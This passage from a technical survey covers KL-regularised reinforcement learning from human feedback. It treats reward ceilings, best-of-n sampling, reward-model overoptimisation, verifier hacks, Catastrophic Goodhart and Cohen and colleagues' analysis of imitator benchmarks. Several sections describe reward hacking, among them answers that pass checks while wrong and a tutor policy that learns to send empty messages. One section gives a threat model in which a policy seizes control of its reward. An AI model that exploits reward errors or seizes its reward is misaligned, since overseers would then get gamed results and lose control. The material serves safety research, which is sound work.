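The data must also cover the right responses. Earlier analyses reached the 1/ε rate only by assuming that samples from the reference policy are informative about every response that any policy might give. *Nearly Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same rate by assuming only that the samples are informative about the optimal policy's responses. Its method subtracts a margin for uncertainty from each estimated reward, so that the policy doesn't favour a response merely because its reward was overestimated. The paper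 also proves that no method can improve on the 1/ε rate by more than logarithmic factors.

Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, extends the analysis to discounted problems with many steps. The learner can query a simulator at any of m pairs of a state and an action, and H is the effective horizon. Up to logarithmic factors, and for small enough ε, the number of samples needed is

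mH³ / (ε max{ε, β}).

The best earlier guarantee for small ε grew as H⁵. When ε is 0.01 and β is 0.1, the penalised problem requires about a tenth as many samples as the unpenalised one. In simulations with H = 40, the measured shortfall stayed within a factor of 3.6 of the predicted rate as the number of samples per pair rose from 100 to 30 million.

This saving applies only to the penalised objective. To get within ε of the best unpenalised policy, a learner would have to set β to roughly ε/(H log A), where A is the number of actions, and the requirement would then return to mH³/ε². Liu notes that in a random environment, the number of samples needed to learn the tilted distribution over whole trajectories grows exponentially in H/β.

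### A ceiling on the gain in reward

The bounds in earlier sections limit gains as well as losses. If the reward is sub-Gaussian under the reference policy with variance proxy σ², then

J(π) − J(ρ) ≤ √(2σ²K).

Mroueh points out that this ceiling does not depend on the training algorithm, because σ is a property of the reference policy and the reward. A gain of 3σ requires at least 4.5 nats of KL divergence, and a gain of 5σ requires at least 12.5. The ceiling is higher only if the reward has heavier tails under the reference policy, as a sub-gamma reward does.

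If the reward is normally distributed under the reference policy, π_β reaches the ceiling exactly. Its divergence is σ²/(2β²) and its gain is σ²/β, so the gain grows in proportion to √K as β falls. In 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues measured an approximately linear relationship between reward and √K during RLHF training, and Korbak and colleagues listed it among the regularities that their Bayesian account did not yet explain. A roughly normal reward would explain it for policies that stay close to the optimum for some β.

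The variance proxy should describe how much rewards vary among responses to the same prompt. Rewards also differ between easy and hard prompts, but tuning can't change which prompts users send. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the ceiling still holds if σ² is the average of the per-prompt variance proxies.

### Best-of-n sampling

A developer can also raise the reward without any training, by drawing n responses from the reference policy and keeping the one with the highest reward. This is best-of-n sampling. Its divergence from the reference policy is at most

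ln n − (n − 1)/n.

To derive this, let u be the share of the reference policy's responses to the prompt that score lower than a given response. If no two responses have the same reward and the reward varies continuously, u is uniform between 0 and 1 under the reference policy. The largest of n such ranks is below u with probability uⁿ, so its density is nuⁿ⁻¹. Best-of-n sampling changes the distribution of responses only through their rank, so the divergence is the mean of ln(nuⁿ⁻¹) under the new density. The mean of ln u under that density is −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

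Ties in reward reduce the divergence. If half of all responses are correct and the reward depends only on correctness, best-of-16 sampling almost always finds a correct one, and its K is 0.69 nats instead of the formula's 1.84. Several earlier papers treated the formula as exact. Mroueh proves that it is an upper bound, provided that responses with the same reward keep the same relative probabilities. This extends a 2024 proof by Ahmad Beirami and colleagues that required every response to have a different reward.

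The table compares the ceiling with the gain from best-of-n sampling when the reward is normally distributed. Gains are in standard deviations of the reward.

| n | K in nats | Ceiling √(2K) | Gain from best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.13 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.92 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.69 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.44 | 3.24 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 4.47 | 4.27 |

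Best-of-16 sampling achieves 92 per cent of the possible gain for its divergence, so even a perfect training algorithm could improve on it only slightly at the same K. At higher divergences, sampling takes much more compute, because each additional nat requires almost three times as many responses for every prompt, whereas the compute for training is spent only once.

### Measured overoptimisation curves

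The ceiling applies to the proxy reward, which is the reward model's score. How well the responses match what people want may stop improving much earlier, a problem known as overoptimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. Finally, they optimised GPT-3 policies, most with 1.2 billion parameters, against the proxies using best-of-n sampling or PPO.

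The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d = √K and fitted coefficients a and b, the gold score relative to the reference policy followed

- d(a − bd) for best-of-n sampling,
- d(a − b ln d) for reinforcement learning.

Gao and colleagues chose the first form using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it still fitted well when they tested it up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. As the proxy models grew larger, b fell smoothly, which allowed more optimisation before the gold score declined. More comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 learned almost nothing.

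For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the response that a small proxy scored highest changed with n. The best of 10 responses was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a passage about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55. The curves are smooth only after averaging over many prompts.

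The fitted forms are consistent with the square-root ceiling over a middle range of K. Gao and colleagues scaled the gold score to a variance of 1, so for small K its gain can be at most about 1.41d. The form for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, which would break this limit, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the form probably fails there. For large K, both forms fall faster than linearly in d. If the gold score is sub-Gaussian with variance proxy 1, it can't fall by more than 1.41d, so neither form can hold for arbitrarily large K. With illustrative values a = 1 and b = 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at K = 4 nats, returns to zero at 16 and would break the limit only beyond about 93.

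Reinforcement learning produced a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same gain. Some changes that training makes to the policy have no effect on the reward but still increase the divergence. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL to compare how strongly different methods have optimised. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

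Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty, which they set to zero in their other experiments. At a given K, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score. It affected the gold score in the same way as stopping training earlier, although they warn that this result may depend on their training settings. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from tuning than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same K.

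Later work found similar curves without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the policy directly on human comparisons. With GPT-4 as the judge, the tuned model's win rate against human-chosen answers followed the same form as in reinforcement learning. This form fit with half the typical error of a quadratic in K. Correcting for response length did not remove the decline in win rate and may have made it worse. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes the same pattern in ordinary training runs, where the training reward keeps rising while results on other evaluations peak and then decline. The tuned models often give long, confident answers that score well but are no more helpful.

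### From the proxy to the true reward

Mroueh derives two inequalities relating the gain in the proxy reward r to the gain in the true reward u. For best-of-n sampling, suppose that r and u differ by at most η for every response. The true gain is then at most the ceiling on the proxy gain plus 2η times the total variation distance between best-of-n sampling and the reference policy. For n = 16, this distance is at most 0.78.

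The same reasoning shows that the true gain is at least the proxy gain minus 1.56η. If the proxy reward is normally distributed, best-of-16 sampling is sure to help when η is below 1.13σ. This condition on η is demanding because η is the largest error over all responses, including strange ones absent from the reward model's training data. For any policy, the true gain lags behind the proxy gain by at most 2η, so a wide gap between the proxy and gold curves shows that the proxy has an error of at least half that gap on some responses.

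The second inequality concerns π_β, the optimal policy for the proxy reward. The true gain is at most the proxy gain minus

β log E[exp(e/β)],

where e is r − u minus its average under the reference policy. The expectation E is over responses from the policy that would be optimal for the true reward. Mroueh assumes that this term is at least δ times that policy's divergence from the reference policy, for some positive δ. The bound then becomes the square-root ceiling minus a penalty that grows with divergence, which Mroueh offers as an explanation for the fall in the gold curves.

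However, the subtracted term simplifies to β[ψ_r(1/β) − ψ_u(1/β)], where ψ_r and ψ_u are the centred log moment-generating functions of the two rewards under the reference policy. The term depends on how widely each reward varies, but not on whether the two agree. If r and u were independent with the same distribution, the term would be zero and the bound would allow the full proxy gain, even though tuning on r would not raise u.

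The assumption also weakens as optimisation becomes stronger. If r is sub-Gaussian with variance proxy σ² and u is normal with variance s², δ is at most β(σ²/s² − 1), which goes to zero with β. When both rewards are normal, the bound on the true gain is (σ² + s²)/(2β), which rises as the penalty weakens. The inequality can therefore explain why the true reward improves more slowly than the proxy, but under these assumptions it doesn't predict that the true reward will fall.

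Gao and colleagues separate these two effects. If the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent normal noise, selection on the proxy partly selects for noise, so the true reward rises by a fixed share of the proxy's gain. That share is one half when the true reward and the noise have equal variances. The true reward still rises for as long as the proxy does. They attribute the fall in true reward mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, a proxy trained on data in which longer answers were better may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

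### A KL budget as a limit on harm

The proof of the ceiling does not require r to be the training reward, so the same argument applies to any function of the prompt and response, including a true utility u that nobody can measure. If u is sub-Gaussian under the reference policy with variance proxy σ_u², its expected value changes by at most σ_u√(2K) in either direction.

A KL budget, an upper limit on K, therefore limits harm even if nobody knows how the proxy fails and the training algorithm exploits every error in the reward model. With a budget of 1.84 nats, expected utility can't fall more than 1.92σ_u below that of the reference policy. Some people who work on AI safety value the KL penalty for this guarantee as well as for keeping text fluent.

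The same budget also limits how much tuning can help. An improvement of 3σ_u requires a budget of at least 4.5 nats, and under the bound, tuning with that budget could also cause a loss of 3σ_u. The bound only measures change relative to the reference policy, so it doesn't rule out harm if that policy is already harmful.

The guarantee depends most on σ_u. Because the utility u is unmeasured, σ_u can't be estimated directly and has to come from an argument about how bad the reference policy's responses can be and how often. Knowing only the range of u is not enough at this divergence, since the square-root bound then allows a loss of 96 per cent of that range. Rare disasters also make σ_u much larger than the standard deviation. If one response in a million causes a loss of 1 and all others cause none, the standard deviation is 0.001, but the smallest valid σ_u is 0.19. A policy with a K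 of 1.84 nats can raise the probability of the disaster to about 16 per cent. Best-of-16 sampling has at most the same K but can raise it only to 16 in a million, because the chosen response is always one of 16 ordinary draws. If the losses have heavy enough tails, no finite σ_u exists.

K usually measures the divergence for a single response. If the total harm is the sum of the harm from each response, the limit on the average loss per response still applies. But some harms depend on many responses together, as when a program has one flaw in each of several files. The relevant divergence is then the total over those responses, which is 1,840 nats for 1,000 responses at 1.84 nats each.

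### Penalties in recent training recipes

Developers usually set the penalty weight β rather than K itself. If the reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the optimal policy has K = 1/(2β²). A β of 0.1 therefore gives a K of 50 nats, at which the harm bound allows a loss of 10σ_u. A β of 0.001 gives 500,000 nats. Training normally stops long before it reaches that optimum, in which case the length of training limits K more than the penalty does.

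Recent papers use weights across this range. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a model to review scientific papers, uses GRPO with a weight of 0.1 and keeps the penalty explicitly to prevent overoptimisation. Its reference policy is a frozen copy of the model from the previous training stage. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) uses a weight of 0.001 when training with GRPO on mathematics and programming problems. Its reward comes mostly from checking the final answer or running tests on the code, so the policy has no learned reward model to exploit, though incomplete tests can still reward wrong code.

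With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, neither a β of 0.1 nor one of 0.001 has much effect on the optimal policy. Suppose the reference policy solves a problem 1 per cent of the time. With a β of 0.1, the optimal policy solves it 99.6 per cent of the time and has a K of 4.56 nats. With a β of 0.001, it almost always solves the problem, and K is 4.61 nats, the natural logarithm of 100. K gets no larger because the optimal policy can keep the relative probabilities of all correct answers unchanged. The penalty can still discourage changes that don't raise the reward, such as a drift towards one style of solution.

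The way a program computes the penalty matters too. For a token sampled from π, two common estimates of the divergence are

- K1 = log(π/ρ),
- K3 = ρ/π − 1 − log(ρ/π).

K3 is never negative and usually varies less than K1. Both have the right average, but their gradients differ. Adding K3 to the training loss and differentiating it for fixed samples gives, on average, the gradient of KL(ρ‖π), the reverse divergence. Each sample's gradient also contains the factor ρ/π, which can become arbitrarily large when π gives a token a tiny probability. Adding K1 to the loss in the same way has no effect on average, because its mean gradient is zero. Subtracting K1 from the reward gives the correct gradient.

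*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) tested these choices on Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, with mathematics problems and a β of 0.1. After 150 training steps, the versions with correct gradients did better than the one with K3 in the loss. Subtracting K1 from the reward worked best on problems like those in training, while using K3 in both the reward and the loss worked best on other tasks.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open models, changed its penalty for the same reason. According to *Read on DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a commentary on the company's technical paper, DeepSeek-V3.2's training recipe keeps a KL term but replaces K3 with an unbiased estimate. The change was meant to stabilise large-scale training, because K3 can produce unbounded gradients when the policy gives a token a far lower probability than the reference policy does.

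There are also reasons to drop the penalty. Computing it requires the reference policy's probability for every token, so a second model has to run throughout training. Gao and colleagues left it out of most of their experiments because the penalty widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. Their results suggest that a developer can get the same gold score without a penalty by stopping earlier. A developer can also keep to a KL budget without a penalty by measuring K during training and stopping when it reaches the limit.

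## When a small KL divergence gives little protection

A KL budget K limits harm only if it is small compared with the rarity of the worst outcomes, the losses have light tails under the benchmark policy, and people have good reason to trust the benchmark. Any of these conditions can fail even when K is small.

### Rare disasters

Suppose a disaster has probability p under the benchmark. In the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, let f be ln(1/p) if the disaster happens and 0 otherwise. Then exp(f) is 1/p with probability p and 1 otherwise, so its mean under the benchmark is 2 − p, which is less than 2. The mean of f under π is ln(1/p) times the probability of the disaster under π. The inequality becomes

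P_π(disaster) ≤ (K + ln 2) / ln(1/p).

For a one-in-a-million disaster and the running example's K of 4.44 nats, the right-hand side is 5.13/13.8, or about 37 per cent. The bound is nearly tight here, because a policy that can choose the disaster raises the disaster's probability to 36.9 per cent at this divergence if it keeps the relative probabilities of all other outcomes unchanged.

The K needed to cause the disaster with a given probability grows only logarithmically as the disaster becomes rarer under the benchmark. If the disaster were a million times rarer, at one in a trillion, a policy with the same K could still cause it 18 per cent of the time.

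For small K the formula is too crude, since the ln 2 leaves a limit of 5 per cent even when K is zero. The earlier formula for the smallest K that a given change in probability requires is exact. Raising a one-in-a-million disaster to 1 per cent requires

0.01 ln(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 ln(0.99/0.999999) = 0.092 − 0.010 = 0.082 nats.

To guarantee at most 1 per cent, a developer therefore needs a KL budget of about 0.08 nats, roughly a fiftieth of 4.44. Within that budget, tuning can raise a normally distributed reward by only 0.4 standard deviations.

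Many faults are much more common than one in a million. For example, a model that learns from automatically checked answers can produce hacks, which are incorrect answers that pass the check. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that a KL penalty keeps the probability of hacks small only if the divergence and the reference policy's probability of hacking are both small. The penalty compares the two policies and doesn't measure whether answers are correct.

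*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) proves that when the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies the probability of every accepted answer to a prompt by the same factor. Hacks therefore keep their share of the accepted answers, whatever the penalty weight. Suppose the reference policy solves a problem honestly 8 per cent of the time and hacks the check 2 per cent of the time. An optimal policy tuned to pass 99 per cent of the time has a KL divergence of only 2.2 nats from the reference, but it hacks 19.8 per cent of the time, almost ten times as often as before.

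### Heavy-tailed rewards

In these examples, shifting probability to a rare outcome increases the KL divergence in proportion to the logarithm of the outcome's rarity. If rewards grow faster than this logarithm as outcomes become rarer, a policy can gain a very large expected reward with a tiny divergence.

Suppose that under the benchmark the reward exceeds t with probability 1/t², for every t above 1. The mean reward is 2, and rewards above a million occur once in a trillion runs. A new policy raises the probability of those rewards to 0.001 and otherwise behaves like the benchmark. Its divergence is

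0.001 ln(0.001/10⁻¹²) + 0.999 ln 0.999 ≈ 0.02 nats.

The average reward above a million is two million, so the policy's mean reward rises by about 2,000. A policy that instead moves a probability of 0.0001 to rewards above a billion has a divergence of only 0.003 nats, and its mean rises by 200,000. (The χ² divergence, which averages squared probability ratios, is about a million in the first case.)

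The KL divergence needed per unit of added reward explains this. Let F(t) be the probability that the benchmark's reward exceeds t. Moving a small probability m above t adds at most m ln(1/F(t)) nats of KL divergence and raises the mean reward by about mt or more. The divergence needed per unit of added reward is therefore at most about ln(1/F(t))/t. As t grows, this ratio stays constant for an exponential tail, rises for a normal tail, and falls to zero for a heavy tail, which shrinks more slowly than every exponential.

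A reward can have a heavy tail even if its variance and all its higher moments are finite. If the reward exceeds t with probability F(t) = exp(−√t), the KL divergence needed per unit of expected reward gained is about 1/√t, which also goes to zero as t grows. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a family of such tails, for which the log moment-generating function can be infinite at every positive λ. It replaces KL with Rényi divergence, which gives large probability ratios more weight.

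### Catastrophic Goodhart

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, apply this construction to tuning language models. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error.

"Catastrophic Goodhart" proves that for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, another distribution can have an arbitrarily high mean and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from it. It also proves that a language model can produce such a distribution of rewards, because its environment adds no randomness and the reward depends only on the finished text. So if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed and the true utility is light-tailed, some sequence of policies has expected proxy reward that goes to infinity while its KL divergence from the reference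 policy goes to zero. The expected true utility of these policies approaches that of the reference policy.

The outcome is "catastrophic" in the sense that all the optimisation is wasted. These policies are no worse than the reference policy, so the harm bound of the previous section still holds. That bound fails if the true losses are heavy-tailed. With a tail of 1/t², for example, a policy at the same KL divergence of 0.02 nats could have an expected utility 2,000 lower than the reference policy's.

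With light-tailed errors, the result can be the opposite. If X and V are independent under the reference policy and V has no upper limit, the expected utility of the optimal policy grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. This is because exp((V + X)/β) is the product of exp(V/β) and exp(X/β), so tilting by the proxy tilts V exactly as if there were no error. This argument works at every β only if the tails are lighter than exponential. With an exponential tail, the normalising constant is infinite once β is small enough, and no optimal policy exists.

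Kwa and colleagues show that tails also matter when, instead of limiting KL divergence, someone keeps only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold and then raises the threshold. If the error X is independent of the utility V and has a sufficiently heavier tail, a very high score is almost always due to a large error, and the average utility of the selected responses returns to its starting value. If instead the tail of X is lighter than every exponential and V has no upper limit, the average utility grows without limit.

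They also simulated best-of-n sampling with n up to 65,536. With normally distributed errors, utility kept rising. With most of the heavy-tailed errors they tried, it rose until n was about 100 or 1,000 and then declined. K is at most 3.6 nats when n is 100 and 5.9 nats when n is 1,000.

Kwa and colleagues also trained a language model with 1 billion parameters using PPO. They treated an ordinary reward model's score as the true utility and created a proxy reward by adding a heavy-tailed bonus that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. The training program automatically adjusted the KL penalty to aim for a divergence of 0.5 nats. Midway through, the model wrote reasonable text with more "the" than usual. By the end, it used "the" a very large number of times and the proxy reward had passed a billion. If most responses looked like this, the policy was far more than 0.5 nats from where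 it started, so the experiment shows an adaptive penalty failing to hold its target and doesn't reproduce the theorem's low-divergence policies.

Training might never find those policies. If a response occurs once in a trillion samples, an algorithm that learns from its own samples won't come across it by chance. It needs rewards that increase gradually towards that response, as they did with the bonus for each additional "the". A commenter raised a related objection to an earlier post by Kwa, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, which claimed that it could be impossible to tell from such a policy's actions whether it was exploiting errors. The commenter argued that the training run would have to include some of the extreme rewards, which would be easy to catch as outliers. Kwa changed "impossible" to "difficult", adding that future training methods may be harder to inspect. The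 behaviour can be difficult to detect for someone who sees only the responses. If its probability is 0.0001 per response, a check of 1,000 responses would miss it about 90 per cent of the time.

### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 2. The scores were approximately normal, except that Starling's scores for random tokens were consistent with either a light or a heavy tail.

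Random samples provide little information about extreme scores, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling rated highly. The highest-scoring one was so improbable under Llama 2 that a policy using it 1 per cent of the time would have a K of 13.35 nats, yet its mean score would rise by less than 0.03. Optimising against this reward model in that way is therefore extremely inefficient. However, the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, so a heavier tail elsewhere is still possible.

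*Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) reports a measurement that agrees with the earlier one. It used a newer reward model with 8 billion parameters to score partial solutions to competition problems. The full score distributions were irregular, but a normal curve fitted the top 20 per cent well in every case examined.

The top 20 per cent is still far from the one-in-a-million scores that matter for a low-divergence policy, and estimating the shape of a tail requires many extreme values. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) describes the standard method, which fits a shape parameter ξ to values above a high threshold. A positive ξ means the tail falls off like a power of t, such as 1/t², while ξ = 0 means it falls off exponentially. With 100 values above the threshold, the standard error at ξ = 0 is about 0.1, so an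 estimate of 0.1 could easily come from an exponential tail.

A reward model with a limited input length has finitely many possible scores, so its reward is bounded and can't grow to infinity as it does in the theorem. But a bounded reward can still behave like a heavy-tailed one over the range that training reaches. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates a tail index for scores between 0 and 1 by measuring how responses become rarer as scores approach 1, which is a different property from the heavy tails discussed here.

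### Light tails without independence

Gao and colleagues found that the gold score eventually falls as optimisation continues, although the guarantee for light-tailed errors seems to imply that more optimisation always helps if reward models are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the assumption that error and utility are independent, which they consider unrealistic. They construct a case in which both are light-tailed and the error averages zero at every level of utility, but selecting ever higher proxy scores brings the average utility back to its starting value.

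Measured scores show one way independence fails. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) scored 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Correct responses had higher average scores, but the scores of incorrect responses often varied more, so the very highest-scoring responses may be mostly incorrect.

To see the effect of this pattern under a KL penalty, suppose half of the reference policy's answers are correct. The scores of correct answers are normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and those of incorrect answers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5. The table gives the optimal policy for several penalty weights.

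| Penalty weight β | K in nats | Mean score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 0 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 1.25 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 60% |
| 0.625 | 2.08 | 3.1 | 50% |
| 0.333 | 10.19 | 6.6 | 7% |

The mean score keeps rising, but accuracy peaks at half a nat and then falls. All the tails are normal, so accuracy can fall even without a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues conclude that RLHF's success so far must be due partly to something other than the KL term, such as the structure of the reward models' errors.

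### A benchmark that only imitates a trusted policy

When the trusted policy is human demonstrators' behavior, developers can't compute its action probabilities, so they use a model trained to predict the demonstrators instead. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this substitution can remove the protection of a KL budget even if the model predicts as well as the data allow.

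Training an imitator makes the divergence from the trusted policy to the imitator small, and a KL budget limits the divergence from the learned policy to the imitator, but neither limits the divergence from the learned policy to the trusted one. Suppose the demonstrators never take a certain action, and the imitator gives it a probability of one in a million after about a million similar situations in which nobody took it. That estimate is sensible because the data can't rule out an action that rare. By the rare-event bound, a policy within 4.44 nats of the imitator can take the action 37 per cent of the time. A policy that does so has infinite divergence from the demonstrators, because they never take the action.

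A Bayesian imitator gives each of many candidate models of the demonstrators a prior weight, updates the weights according to how well each model predicted the recorded actions, and predicts with the weighted average. More data reduces the weight of models that are wrong in familiar situations. But models that have agreed so far can predict different actions in a new kind of situation, and the existing data can't distinguish between them, so the imitator has to spread its probability over all of those actions.

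Cohen and colleagues formalise this with Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every computable model and gives a model with a program of s bits a prior weight of 2⁻ˢ. Let C(·) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something. Let E be an event that happens for the first time at the end of a history h, U a computable utility function with values between 0 and 1, and ξ(h) the probability that the predictor had given to the history. The theorem says that for every v below the highest achievable expected utility, some policy earns more than v while its divergence from the imitator, over the rest of its life, is at most Δ bits, where

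Δ = d + C(U) + C(E) + C(v ξ(h)).

The constant d covers the code for a search over policies, Bayes' rule and a few conditions. It doesn't depend on the event or on how long the agent acts. (The paper prints the limit as Δ/log 2. In nats, the proof gives the smaller value Δ ln 2.)

The proof has four steps.

1. Take any candidate model and build a modified version that behaves identically until E happens and from then on follows a policy π° that earns more than v.
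2. The modification lengthens the program by at most Δ bits, so the modified candidate has at least 2^(−Δ) times the prior weight of the original.
3. Both candidates predicted the same actions before E, so no amount of earlier data changes the ratio of their weights.
4. When E happens, the modified candidates together have a weight of at least 2^(−Δ). The imitator therefore gives every sequence of future actions at least 2^(−Δ) times its probability under π°, and the logarithm of the ratio is at most Δ bits.

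The policy incurs this KL divergence only once, when it switches to π°, however long it then follows π°. Before the event, it can imitate the benchmark exactly, which adds no KL divergence and leaves the full KL limit available for the switch. More demonstrations help only by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity.

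The theorem shows that a policy can achieve high expected utility with a small KL divergence, but it doesn't show that high expected utility is harmful. Cohen and colleagues separately assume that the utility function is imperfect and that policies which come close to maximising it are dangerous, for example because the surest way to a high reward is to seize control of how the reward is set. The theorem also assumes ideal prediction and unlimited computing time.

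The size of Δ matters too. The term C(v ξ(h)) can be kept small even though ξ(h) is a tiny and complicated number, because v can be chosen to make the product a power of two while still securing at least half of the best possible utility. If the history had a probability of 2 to the power −10¹², writing down the exponent would take about 40 bits plus a small overhead, and ten more bits would bring the policy within 0.1 per cent of the best. The program for the search and the utility function probably takes more bits than this. If Δ were 1,000 bits, the construction would use 693 nats of KL divergence. A budget of 10 nats for an agent's whole life would rule it out. A total budget of 1,840 nats, from 1,000 responses at 1.84 nats each, would allow it if the agent could save the budget and use it all at once.

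### A teacher that says nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. The learned policy played a teacher in a conversation, and the unmodified Mixtral model was both the student and the reference policy. A separate sentiment model scored how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and this score was the teacher's reward. Fixed penalties were hard to tune, so they built a network that could not exceed a set KL budget over a whole 256-token conversation. They trained three policies with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it had learned too little.

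The policies learned to send empty messages. An empty message from the teacher tended to produce an empty reply, which counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. Most of the divergence came from the first few messages. Once these had established the pattern, the reference model also predicted more empty messages, so continuing added very little divergence. The policy with 20 nats of divergence also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more exchanges into the conversation. The policy with 10 nats sent empty messages less consistently.

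GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, compared pairs of transcripts. The percentages show how often it chose the first policy in each pair.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against the reference | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against the reference | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

When the researchers doubled the conversation to 512 tokens and kept the total budget the same, the average divergence per token halved. Empty messages stayed about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. A low divergence per token is therefore a poor guide to how different a long conversation will look, and Cohen and colleagues advise developers to monitor the total divergence.

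Cohen and colleagues also argue that the policies were further from the human writers of the training data than from Mixtral. If a behaviour occurs in one conversation out of 22,000, making it certain takes a KL divergence of 10 nats, and they doubt that teachers repeatedly ignore the student in even that small a share of real conversations. The argument is plausible but informal. Nobody measured the frequency, and a policy that is silent only part of the time needs less than 10 nats. Even with a perfect imitator, a faulty reward and a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats would allow bad behaviour that the humans occasionally showed. The experiment supports the claim that continuing a simple pattern, once begun, adds little KL divergence from a predictive model. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't test whether policies that earn nearly the maximum reward are generally simple.

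### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed alternative is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of the most credible candidate models and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability, the imitator asks a human for help.

Suppose two candidates remain. One predicts that a driver will brake with probability 0.7 and steer with probability 0.3. The other predicts braking with probability 0.6, steering with probability 0.3 and accelerating with probability 0.1. The pessimistic imitator brakes with probability 0.6, steers with probability 0.3, never accelerates, and asks for help with probability 0.1.

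If the true demonstrator is among the remaining candidates, the pessimistic probability of every action is at most the demonstrator's. Each log ratio in the KL divergence is then at least as large as it would be with the demonstrator in the denominator, so

KL(π‖pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(π‖demonstrator).

A policy that stays within a KL budget of the pessimistic imitator therefore stays within the same budget of the trusted policy. An action the demonstrator would never take has probability zero, so it stays forbidden. Cohen and colleagues summarise the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

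A candidate stays in the set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of the candidates that are at least as credible. The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ if α is smaller than δ times the prior weight of the true demonstrator. If describing the demonstrator takes 1,000 bits, α has to be below δ × 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The set can then contain an enormous number of candidates, and they disagree more often as the set grows.

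The drawback is that the agent has to ask for help. In the driving example, a policy that always acts for itself adds at least −ln 0.9, or 0.105 nats, to the KL divergence at that step, so 95 such steps use up a budget of 10 nats. Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda proved in earlier work that the sum of the cubes of the probabilities of asking is finite, so these probabilities go to zero, but the total number of requests can still be infinite. If the probability at step t fell as 1/√t, the sum of the cubes would be finite, but the agent would still ask about 2,000 times in its first million steps.

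Nobody knows how to compute a good approximation of the pessimistic imitator, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it. An ensemble of language models might serve as the set of candidates, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant possibilities. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) takes a related approach and makes the reward model pessimistic, fine-tuning it to avoid overestimating unfamiliar responses. In its experiments, policies trained on this reward did not need a KL penalty, whereas policies trained on the ordinary proxy did much worse without one.

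Readers who discussed *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* online questioned how useful any imitator can be as a benchmark. One wrote that the plan works until someone wants an AI to do something people can't. Another answered that extrapolating normal behaviour may be no harder than extrapolating rewards. The reply was that rewards extrapolate further, because a person can reward a cure for malaria without recognising the intermediate steps as things they might do. Cohen and colleagues partly concede the point, since they expect their method to allow performance somewhat beyond the human level but offer no route to the best performance possible.

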